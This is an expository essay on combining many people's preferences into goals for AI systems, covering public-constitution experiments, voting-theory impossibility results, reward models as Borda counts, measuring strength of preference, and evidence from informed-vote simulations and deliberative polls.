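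*Alignment as Jurisprudence* welcomes the experiment but calls it "a kind of rule by the majority", which is too simple a description of how statements were selected. The two groups' approval rates for a chosen statement had to multiply to at least 0.723. Since neither rate can exceed 1, both had to be at least 0.723, so by Polis's estimates at least 72% of *each* group supported every chosen statement. Proposals X and Y would both have failed badly. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is right about people whom the software did not identify as a group. If 10% of each opinion group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else supported it, it would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and enter the constitution. Even with 20% of each group opposed, it would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and only narrowly miss the cut-off.

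The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When users raised contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively, while the other model was more likely to refuse. These results show that training a chatbot on publicly chosen principles need not make it less capable, but they don't establish that the chatbot does what the voters asked. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the public model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle.

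### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI has used public approval in a more advisory way. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a fuller attempt with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

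Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. They did not read or vote on the Model Spec. To compare their preferences with the document, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

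The 80% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, a random ranking would match people's choices about 50% of the time. The ranker had also already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, so the figure doesn't cover subjects OpenAI left out.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning participants' rankings of particular answers into general rules. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the document, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that people would want a chatbot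 to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the reasons of a million people.

The company then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its staff considered risks that individual rankings could not reveal, such as whether a permissive rule might allow large-scale political manipulation. CAV assigns roughly this work to its evidence criterion, but here the company did it internally and could reject a popular proposal. Changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy were also less likely to succeed, so public approval had the least influence on the most powerful rules.

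OpenAI lists several weaknesses in its own work. Participants had to be able to read English, and nobody asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. They also judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Someone might rank an erotic story highly without considering how a rule allowing it would affect children. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

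Bachmann and colleagues would extend collective decisions much further. They treat a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a procedure that turns people's preferences into a decision, so they can judge it by the standards that theorists apply to voting rules. They also identify points throughout development where the public could have a say, including the choice of training data, its labels and the training objectives. The earliest is whether anyone should build an AI system for a given purpose at all, whereas voters in the Anthropic and OpenAI projects were choosing how a chatbot should behave after a company had already decided to build it. Bachmann and colleagues report no trial of their framework with real participants.

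## What is lost when votes are averaged

Honest, well-informed voters would remove some of the faults of approval data, but not all. Reasonable people can vote for goals that contradict one another, and the rule for combining their votes can determine the winner. A count of votes also leaves out how much each voter cares. And before any votes can be counted, someone has to decide who may vote.

### Majorities that contradict each other

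Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are deciding whether their town should build a library (p) and a swimming pool (q). Ann wants both, Ben wants only the library, and Cara wants only the pool. They vote on p, on q, and on "both p and q".

| | p (library) | q (pool) | Both p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three voters has a consistent view, but a majority wants the town to build a library, a majority wants it to build a pool, and a majority opposes building both. No AI could satisfy all three majorities at once.

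Legal scholars noticed the same problem in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three judges hearing a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. If the judges' opinions are as in the table, most find a valid contract and most find a breach, but most also find him not liable. He wins if the court counts votes on the verdict and loses if it counts votes on the two premises.

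List and Pettit prove that other voting methods can't escape the problem either. They consider any procedure that takes a complete and consistent set of judgments from each person and produces one set for the group. They ask it to meet three conditions:

1. *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of consistent individual views.
2. *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which view.
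3. *Systematicity*: the group's answer to each statement depends only on people's answers to that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can always give the group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logic. "Complete" means that, for each statement, the group accepts either the statement or its negation, and "closed" means that it accepts whatever follows from its other judgments.

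The town's vote is enough to prove this for a group of three. Given anonymity and systematicity, whether the procedure accepts a statement can depend only on how many people support it. The statements "library", "pool" and "not both" have two supporters each, so the procedure must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. If it rejects all three, it must accept "both" because it has rejected "not both", but "both" implies "library", which it has also rejected.

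### What CAV would do

CAV avoids the contradiction by comparing whole sets of answers, which means giving up systematicity. The next table shows each consistent plan's total distance from Ann's, Ben's and Cara's answers, using three ways of counting disagreements.

| Plan | Counting p, q and "both" | Also counting "not both" | Counting only p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build both | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
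| Library only | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 |
| Pool only | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| Build neither | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

When we count the three original answers, three plans tie at 4. Changing the exponent in the average doesn't break the tie, because each plan has the same three distances in a different order. Evidence or compactness must therefore break it. Evidence could settle the contract case, because there is a fact about whether a valid contract existed, but it can't settle what the town should want. Compactness would probably favour building one facility, since one goal takes fewer words to state than two. It might then favour the library over the swimming pool for the poor reason that "library" is the shorter name.

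The other two columns show how easily the tie breaks. If the questionnaire lists "not both" as a separate statement, the single-facility plans win. If the metric counts only p and q, the town builds both. Counting only p and q keeps redundant questions from affecting the result, but another of List and Pettit's examples shows a drawback.

Three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each premise has a two-to-one majority. If the metric counts only the premises, accepting all of them gives a total distance of 3 from the workers' views, while adopting any one worker's view gives 4, so the company makes a sacrifice that every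 owner opposes. If the metric also counts the conclusion, the totals become 6 and 4, and the owners keep their pay rise.

Which result is better depends on the decision. The workers are spending their own money, so their unanimous refusal should carry a lot of weight. A court has to give reasons that later courts can follow, which makes counting votes on the premises more attractive. A general-purpose AI would face both kinds of decision, and a single gobs metric would treat them alike.

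### Ways around the theorem

In practice, groups avoid contradictions by relaxing one of List and Pettit's demands. One way is to hope that people's views fall into a convenient pattern. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that this works if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority's answers are then those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent. Ann, Ben and Cara can't form such a line. The votes on the library and the pool require Ann to stand in the middle, but she is the only supporter of "both", so she would have an opponent on each side.

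Discussion may bring people closer to such a pattern, which is a reason to talk before voting, as Goertzel wanted in coherent blended volition. But nobody can guarantee that billions of people will fit it on every question an AI might face.

A group can also give one person or a small committee the final word, but this gives up anonymity. Company directors often have this role, and shareholders can revolt if the directors use it badly. The group can instead vote on some statements first and derive the rest, as a court does when it counts only the votes on the premises. This works if people agree on which statements come first, but List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Someone might start from the belief that the town can't afford both facilities and work backwards to decide which one it should build.

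The last practical option is to accept only statements with very strong support and leave the others undecided. With k statements, the accepted ones are certain to be consistent if each has the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the group. For the town's three questions, that is more than two-thirds. No statement has that much support, so the town decides nothing. For the 275 statements in Huang and colleagues' poll on chatbot principles, it would be more than 274/275, or no more than three dissenters among 1,002 participants. Most of those statements have little logical connection to one another, so a lower threshold would usually avoid contradictions, but it could not guarantee this. List and Pettit warn that a group that insists on near-unanimity will usually be unable to get anything done.

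### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Many votes are comparisons instead of yes-or-no judgments. For example, a rater might say which of two chatbot answers is better. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous theorem about such preferences in 1951. It concerns procedures that take each voter's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group, and it has four conditions:

1. The procedure works for every combination of rankings.
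2. If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
3. The group's choice between A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two, and not on what anyone thinks of C.
4. No voter is a dictator whose preferences always prevail.

No procedure can meet all four conditions and always produce a ranking without cycles. Baum gives the classic example of a cycle. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the group chooses, most voters would rather have a different one.

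List and Pettit's theorem resembles Arrow's, but they explain in a 2004 sequel, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, that neither is a trivial consequence of the other. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to CAV, whose inputs are sets of goals and beliefs instead of rankings, so the town's contradiction is a closer model of CAV's difficulties.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to some inputs. Majority rule works when there are only two options. It also works for an odd number of voters when the options lie along a scale, such as possible tax rates, and each voter likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other rate. The theorem also does not apply to numerical ratings, because they contain more information than rankings, but adding ratings up makes sense only if a 7 means the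 same thing for everyone.

Having people approve or disapprove of each item separately can also avoid this problem, if their judgment of an item doesn't depend on what else is available. But it often does. For example, someone may approve of a chatbot's mediocre answer until they see a better one.

### Borda counts in chatbot training

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives each option points for its position in each voter's ranking. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. The rule violates Arrow's third condition. According to Stanford's chapter, it does meet a weaker version, which allows the group's choice between A and B to depend also on how many options each voter ranks between them.

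Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A would beat either rival by three votes to two, but B wins the Borda count with 7 points to 6 for A and 2 for C. If the organisers remove C, A wins, so C affects the result even though nobody ranks it first. B's victory is still defensible, because nobody ranks B last and two of the five voters rank A last. Anyone choosing a voting rule has to weigh the majority's first choice against what the other voters find acceptable.

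Developers who fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons may be using a Borda count without realising it. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when raters differ in ways the training data don't record, such a model ranks the answers as a Borda count would.

To see why, suppose the five voters are raters, A, B and C are chatbot answers, and the developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair. The standard fitting method adjusts the reward model's scores until the model predicts the correct total number of wins for each answer. The answer with the most wins, which is also the Borda winner, therefore gets the highest score. Here the scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

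Stanford's chapter describes a similar result for direct preference optimisation, which uses no reward model. This method favours the answer most likely to win against another answer drawn from the original chatbot, so its choice depends partly on how often that chatbot wrote each answer. In the example, if A and B are equally common, B scores higher when C makes up more than a fifth of the answers, and A scores higher when C makes up less.

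According to the chapter, the match with a Borda count may not be exact in practice. Developers may collect more comparisons of long or controversial answers, and different raters may judge different pairs. Such decisions can change the effective voting rule even if nobody intended this.

### Mild majorities and strong minorities

A hypothetical town of 100 people is deciding whether a music festival should continue past midnight. Sixty would mildly enjoy the extra hours, ten live beside the field and dread them, and thirty don't care. The extra hours would win an approval vote 60 to 10. These are the proportions in Yudkowsky's example of a muddled majority and a strong minority. If we instead add up how much people care, the neighbours should prevail when each of them cares more than six times as much as each supporter.

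Ratings are the simplest way to measure this. On a scale from −10 to 10, the supporters might each answer 1, for a total of 60, and the neighbours −10, for a total of −100. But one person's 10 is hard to compare with another's, and some people refuse to put a number on certain values at all. Baum gives the example of one person who thinks excessive pollution is always wrong and another who thinks denying anyone the right to drive as they like is always wrong. Taken literally, their views have infinite strength in opposite directions. An AI can reach a decision by capping the strength of both views, but it then misrepresents what these people believe.

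Quadratic voting gives each voter the same number of credits to spend across many issues, and casting n votes on one issue takes n² credits. The first vote takes 1 credit, the second takes 3 more and the third 5 more, so people buy many votes only on issues that matter a lot to them. If everyone in the town has 100 credits, the ten neighbours could each spend all of theirs to cast 10 votes. Their 100 votes would defeat the 60 votes of supporters who each spent one credit.

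The credits still can't be used to compare one person's concerns with another's, because they measure only how much an issue matters to someone relative to their other concerns. Someone with ten urgent problems can spend 10 credits on each, which buys about 3 votes per problem, while someone with a single grievance can spend all 100 credits on it and cast 10 votes. People whose lives are going badly in many ways would appear to care only moderately about each problem.

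Strong feelings also don't always deserve more influence. People who hate a minority may feel as strongly about it as the festival's neighbours do about sleep, and either method would count their hatred. A common answer is to set limits that no vote can cross, such as rights to safety, belief and privacy. These protect people whether or not they can outvote their opponents, but someone has to decide what the rights are and how far they extend.

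Rights can also conflict with what everyone prefers, as the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970. Stanford's chapter uses a version of his example in which a prude and a libertine have one controversial book. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. If each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book, the prude refuses and the libertine reads it, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

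The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. CAV counts wishes like these along with people's wishes for their own lives. An AI could ignore wishes about other people, but many of them are good, such as not wanting strangers to learn how to make bombs. A poll question like "Should the chatbot discuss this book?" doesn't separate people who don't want to discuss it themselves from those who want to stop others.

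Yudkowsky considered avoiding the tyranny of the majority by having the AI carry out each individual's extrapolated wish instead. He rejected this as a starting point because the programmers would have to permanently fix the rules for how individuals affect each other, whereas a collective procedure could later choose to give individuals more control. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only what is in an infant's mind might produce something very strange, since a six-month-old has no wish to grow into an adult. He thought most people would want to overrule such an outcome, and he asked critics whether they were sure they didn't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority".

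His preference for caution gives minorities some protection, because an AI that acts only on broad agreement is less likely to be turned against them. But if the majority is already persecuting them, the same AI may not step in to help.

### Whose views, and measured how

Before anyone counts a vote, designers must make two of the three decisions that Baum assigns to them: whose views count (which he calls standing) and how to measure those views. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it would need a rule for whom to consult before it could ask anyone. American women, for example, gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

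The choice of whom to count can by itself determine the result. Baum points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. An AI that counts only adults would learn somewhat different values than one that counts everyone. Future generations can't answer a survey, although a powerful AI's choices might affect them more than anyone alive. Someone could vote on their behalf, but designers would have to choose that representative. Animals raise the same problem. If AIs ever deserve a say, people could copy them until they outnumbered human voters.

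How views are measured matters just as much, since different methods give different answers for the same person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behaviour would speed, while one that asked how she ought to drive would save fuel. Either her behaviour or her answer could be taken as her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies on how much people value the future, in which yearly discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit of 100 in ten years counts as about 186 today, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Some of this variation arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the methods.

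He concludes that collecting society's views doesn't spare designers from making ethical decisions, and at most reduces how far they impose their own views. That reduction is still worthwhile, because a company that chooses only the voters and the questions controls less than one that also writes the answers, and outsiders can examine those choices if the company publishes them. Bachmann and colleagues add that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of an AI's development. They want the public to settle these weights too, perhaps through a council that consults experts, though somebody would have to choose the council.

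Satisfying people's preferences also may not benefit them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that combined preferences may not track people's welfare, what is valuable, or what is morally acceptable. A sincere and informed voter can support a tax that makes her own life worse because she thinks it is fair. Her vote reflects her principles, and it would be a mistake to count it as a benefit to her. The total can also count the same interests twice, as when a parent votes for whatever is best for his child and the child votes too.

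Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that they may be unable to weigh some of these on one scale. They also object that developers confuse judgments about one particular standard with judgments about what is best overall. A rater might think that one answer is more honest and another more comforting. Asking only which she prefers makes her trade one quality against the other, and the training data don't record how she weighed them.

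One proposal is to give each AI standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have the people it affects agree on them. Many different AIs could then serve people with different values, so nobody would need to combine all of humanity's preferences into one set of goals. This seems sensible for chatbots and self-driving cars. It helps less with a machine powerful enough to shape everyone's future, the kind CEV and CAV were meant for. The people negotiating the standards would also need a rule for when they can't agree.

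### What can be said for averaging

In the comments on *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel argues that human gobses are very similar compared with the ones that could exist. That similarity limits the damage from the town's contradiction without resolving it. If Ann, Ben and Cara also agreed on a thousand other statements, all three of the tied plans would respect that agreement, so the AI would not destroy the town while settling the argument about the pool. If the greatest danger is an AI with goals that are alien to everyone, a flawed average of human goals would be a great improvement. But a minority whose vital interests fall within the small area of disagreement has less reason to be reassured.

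Economics offers a more formal defence of adding people's preferences together. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved a theorem about choices between gambles. It assumes that each person's choices meet the usual standards of rationality, that the group's choices do too, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. The group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

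W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

The U's are numbers that represent how each person chooses between gambles, and the a's are weights. For example, if someone is indifferent between getting the library for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the pool and a 30% chance of nothing, we can give the pool a utility of 1, nothing a utility of 0 and the library 0.7. Unlike a simple vote, these numbers reflect strength of preference. If the group also sides with its members whenever they all prefer the same option, the weights can be positive.

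Researchers could settle part of the argument about the exponent in CAV's average by asking people to choose between gambles. Suppose that a person's utility depends only on how far the AI's goals are from their own. Researchers could offer them a choice between a certain distance of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. If they are indifferent, an exponent of 1 fits them, meaning that their utility falls linearly with distance. If they prefer the certain option, a higher exponent fits them better.

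Harsanyi's theorem provides only partial support because it doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 10 would leave her choices the same but give her ten times as much influence on the sum. Comparing people therefore requires a further judgment about how much each person's utilities count. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. When people disagree about this, they may all support a plan for incompatible reasons, as when two rivals both want a contest because each expects to win.

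Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's sum of utilities ignores whether the way a good is allocated is fair. Suppose two patients need a single dose of medicine and would benefit equally. With equal weights, the sum is the same whether a doctor gives the dose to one of them outright or tosses a coin. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. If they are right, a sum of utilities leaves out something important even when the utilities are accurate.

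Rejecting CAV would not avoid these problems, since any AI that serves a group needs a rule for combining its members' wishes. As Yudkowsky put it, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." CEV would combine extrapolated wishes instead of present ones, but List and Pettit's theorem would apply to the idealised people too, unless reflection brought them all to the same view. CEV's rule of acting only where wishes strongly agree leaves other questions undecided.

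Letting a company set the AI's goals would not help either, unless one person there made every decision. Three directors who voted by majority could reach the same contradiction as Ann, Ben and Cara.

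## Whether votes match what people would want on reflection

A vote records a person's reaction to a question as worded and as they understand it that day. On reflection, after learning the relevant facts and considering the arguments, the same person might want something different. This can happen even when everyone votes sincerely and the totals don't contradict one another, so even a perfect aggregation rule would not remove the difference.

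Suppose 60% of a town approves of a new bypass, but half of these people approve only because they believe the national government will pay for it. If they learned that the town will in fact have to pay, they would withdraw their support, and approval would fall to 30%. An AI that relied on the poll would build a bypass that most residents would not support if they knew the town had to pay.

Opponents can be mistaken too. Let a be the share of people who approve, f the share of those approvers who would switch if informed, and g the share of everyone else who would switch. Then

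informed approval = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

With a = 0.6, f = 0.5 and g = 0, this gives 30%. But if half of the opponents oppose the road only because they wrongly believe it will cross a nature reserve, informed approval is 50%. If three-quarters do, it is 60%, the same as in the poll, even though 60% of the town would have changed sides. The poll measures a and provides no information about f or g.

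Reflection involves more than learning facts. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and reflection "full-consideration" attitudes. Nobody can observe these attitudes, but researchers can change the wording of a question, estimate statistically what better-informed people would say, or give people a few days to discuss an issue. Each method shows a different part of the gap between the views people express and those they would hold on full consideration.

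### Wording and comprehension

A participant in the 2015 reading group proposed that a superintelligence seek humanity's approval by mobile phone. The reply was that most people will say yes to a question containing "applause lights", meaning phrases that people cheer without considering what agreeing commits them to, and that most will say they don't understand a complicated question. The decision then falls to those who did answer, many of whom don't realize that they don't understand the question either.

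Suppose pollsters ask 1,000 people how an AI should trade privacy against security, and 600 say they don't understand the question. Of the 400 who answer, 100 understand it and 300 only think they do. Even if all 100 agree, the 300 can outvote them. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) explains how pollsters have tried to make use of "don't know" answers. They add questions hard enough that more people say they don't know, then treat the remaining answers as a rough measure of informed opinion. The political scientist Scott Althaus objects that the people who drop out come mostly from particular demographic groups, so the poll leaves out their needs as well as their mistakes.

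An experiment in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, illustrates applause lights. In the 1980s, researchers asked random parts of the sample about the same area of public spending in different words. More than 60% said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but fewer than a third said so about "welfare". The phrases aren't perfect synonyms, since "welfare" suggests particular programmes, so part of the difference may reflect real opinions about those programmes.

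A 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman removes that doubt. They asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although both groups had the same options.

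A 50-point difference is larger than almost any effect of information described below, and it arises without any false beliefs. But the problem was unfamiliar, and each student saw only one description. James Druckman found in 2004 that such framing effects often shrink or vanish when people also hear the opposing description, or discuss the problem with others who heard it. An organiser can therefore reduce the effect somewhat, with little effort, by showing voters both descriptions.

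### Why errors might cancel

The best defence of raw votes is that individual mistakes don't matter much to the total. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this for questions with a right answer. If 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued similarly that a person's answers to opinion polls vary at random around a fairly stable underlying preference, and that averaging removes most of the variation, so collective opinion can be sensible even when many individual answers are not.

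Voters may also need less information than a test of their knowledge suggests. The political scientist Samuel Popkin gave the example of President Ford, who in 1976 tried to eat a tamale without removing the corn husk. Popkin thought Mexican American voters could reasonably infer that Ford knew little about their lives. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels says that neither he nor Popkin has any idea whether this was a reliable sign that Ford cared less about these voters than his rival Ronald Reagan did.

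Cancellation depends on independence. If each voter's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error among n voters is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

As n grows, the second term disappears and the first remains. Taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the average.

| Number of voters | Standard error if errors are independent | Standard error if ρ = 0.1 |
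|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.32 |

If voters' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, a million voters are about as accurate as ten independent ones. Shared errors are an even bigger problem for Condorcet's theorem. If a common false belief lowers each voter's chance of being right from 55% to 45%, the majority of 1,001 voters will be wrong about 99.9% of the time.

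People's errors are correlated because they read the same news, went to similar schools and trust the same leaders. The American Prospect's *Irrational Voter* quotes two of Bartels's examples. In 1988, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under President Clinton, though it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Such errors may favour each party in turn over several elections, but they don't necessarily cancel out within any one poll, because supporters of the president's party have no similar reason to make the opposite mistake.

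People can also create a shared error on purpose. Bartels mentions a major study of the 2000 presidential election suggesting that George W. Bush's very narrow victory depended on his having more money for television ads in contested states during the final weeks. If powerful AI systems took their goals from polls, people would have much more to gain from influencing them.

### Simulating an informed public

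Bartels tested the cancelling argument in *Uninformed votes* (1996), which sets out two hypotheses. The first is that cues and shortcuts let uninformed people vote as if they were fully informed. The second is that, if they don't, the individual deviations still cancel out in a large electorate. He used surveys from the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 to estimate how each voter would have chosen with full information, based on the choices of better-informed people with similar social characteristics.

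Both hypotheses failed. The average voter's probability of supporting a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Much of this difference cancelled out across the whole electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Bartels later summarised the individual results as showing that voters' actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips.

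Althaus applied the same idea to opinions on policy. Ahlstrom-Vij describes the method step by step:

1. A survey asks people for their policy preferences and background, and tests their political knowledge with questions such as who leads the lower house.
2. A statistical model estimates how the probability of supporting a policy depends on a person's test score and background.
3. The researcher raises everyone's score to the maximum, leaves the rest of their profile alone, and records the new probabilities.
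4. The average of these probabilities is the estimated level of informed support.

The model compares people with better-informed members of their own group, so it doesn't assume that everyone would agree with the best-informed people in the country. Suppose that among retired homeowners in rural areas, 60% of those with low scores support a policy, compared with 45% of those with perfect scores. The estimate for a low-scoring member of this group falls toward 45%, regardless of what informed students in cities think.

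Across all the questions, Althaus found an average change of 12.8 percentage points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. So about half of the individual movement cancels out, which partly supports the defenders of raw votes. But 6.5 points is enough to reverse a close result, and he reports that correcting for knowledge changed the collective preference on nearly half of the questions about governance. The informed public was less conservative on equal rights and the environment, but more conservative on moral questions and on how much government should do. Later research, which extended Bartels's method to include the decision whether to vote, is more favourable to raw votes in one respect. It found that more knowledge mainly raised turnout and strengthened existing leanings, and that the few switches between sides largely cancelled out.

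Ahlstrom-Vij applies the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. A survey asked 2,194 people six knowledge questions and how they had voted. When everyone's score is raised to the maximum, support for remaining rises from 49.4% to 54.5%. The actual vote for remaining was 48.1%, so a shift of this size would have reversed the result.

These figures depend on treating a correlation between knowledge and opinion as causal. People who can name foreign leaders may differ from others in curiosity, confidence or upbringing, and those differences might explain their opinions. Researchers can hold more characteristics constant to address this, but they can go too far. Ahlstrom-Vij gives the example of an authoritarian disposition, which predicts people's politics well. Knowledge may affect whether that disposition develops, so holding it constant would rule out some of the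 change the model is meant to find. If researchers hold nothing constant, they estimate what an average informed person would want, with no connection to the particular voter. Whoever picks the variables therefore decides which of a voter's traits stay the same when the voter becomes informed, much as whoever specifies an ideal adviser decides which of Fred's traits to keep.

Another objection is that knowing who holds which office may not amount to being informed. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people who know this usually know much else about politics, and that scores on short tests match interviewers' independent impressions of how informed people are. The estimated changes are also larger for groups that other evidence suggests are less informed, such as people who left school early. He answers the worry that the tests ignore what it is like to go hungry or face racism by pointing out that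 the model holds income and race constant, and so keeps the knowledge that comes with them. This is reasonable for elections but less convincing for an AI's goals, where the facts that matter may be unknown to everyone in the survey.

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes going further and letting the simulation decide elections. Everyone would vote, and the model would convert the votes into estimates of what informed voters would have chosen. This would implement CEV's first clause, "knew more", for a narrow kind of knowledge. It would also risk the resentment that Goertzel predicted. A man who voted to leave the European Union, and whose vote the model counted as a 55% chance of voting to remain, could fairly object that he hadn't been consulted about the change.

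### Giving people a weekend to think

Researchers can inform people and then ask their views, instead of estimating what informed people would say. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the Deliberative Poll to do this. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small moderated groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and then answers the same questionnaire again in private.

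In one American example, America in One Room, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without taking part. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on the event and focuses mainly on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties.

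Some of the changes were large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Support for DACA, which protects people brought to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61% among Republicans and from 89% to 95% among Democrats. Democrats moved by as much as 40 points on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The two parties' average positions moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals, but slightly further apart on a Green New Deal, a plan for major investment in infrastructure and renewable energy. The control group's views hardly changed.

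The figures for people who began at the extremes need careful interpretation. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal the maximum rating of 10 gave it an average of 6.49 afterwards. People at the top of a scale can only move down, and some will have chosen 10 on a whim, so part of this fall would occur even if they had only been asked the question twice. The researchers' comparisons with the control group are better evidence.

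### Reflection or social pressure

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has long argued that group discussion can push people toward extremes. Members hear more arguments for the view most of them already hold, and they adjust their opinions to keep the others' approval. Sunstein (2000) warns that as this happens, members become reluctant to mention facts that might contradict the emerging consensus. If the people in Dallas were adjusting to each other in this way, their second set of answers would show the group's influence rather than what they would want on reflection.

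The design removes much of this pressure. The organisers assigned people to groups at random, covered arguments on both sides, held no show of hands and did not ask groups to agree. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Under coherent blended volition, by contrast, people would be asked to accept a shared result, which would give them a reason to conform.

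Luskin and colleagues looked for distortions in 21 Deliberative Polls, examining 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. They checked whether opinions within a group became more alike, moved toward the nearer extreme, or moved toward the views of socially advantaged members. They found no strong or regular tendency toward any of these, only a faint tendency for views to become more alike and more moderate. This is good evidence against the crude forms of pressure, but it can't exclude a subtler effect, in which people who have shared meals for three days soften their opinions out of goodwill.

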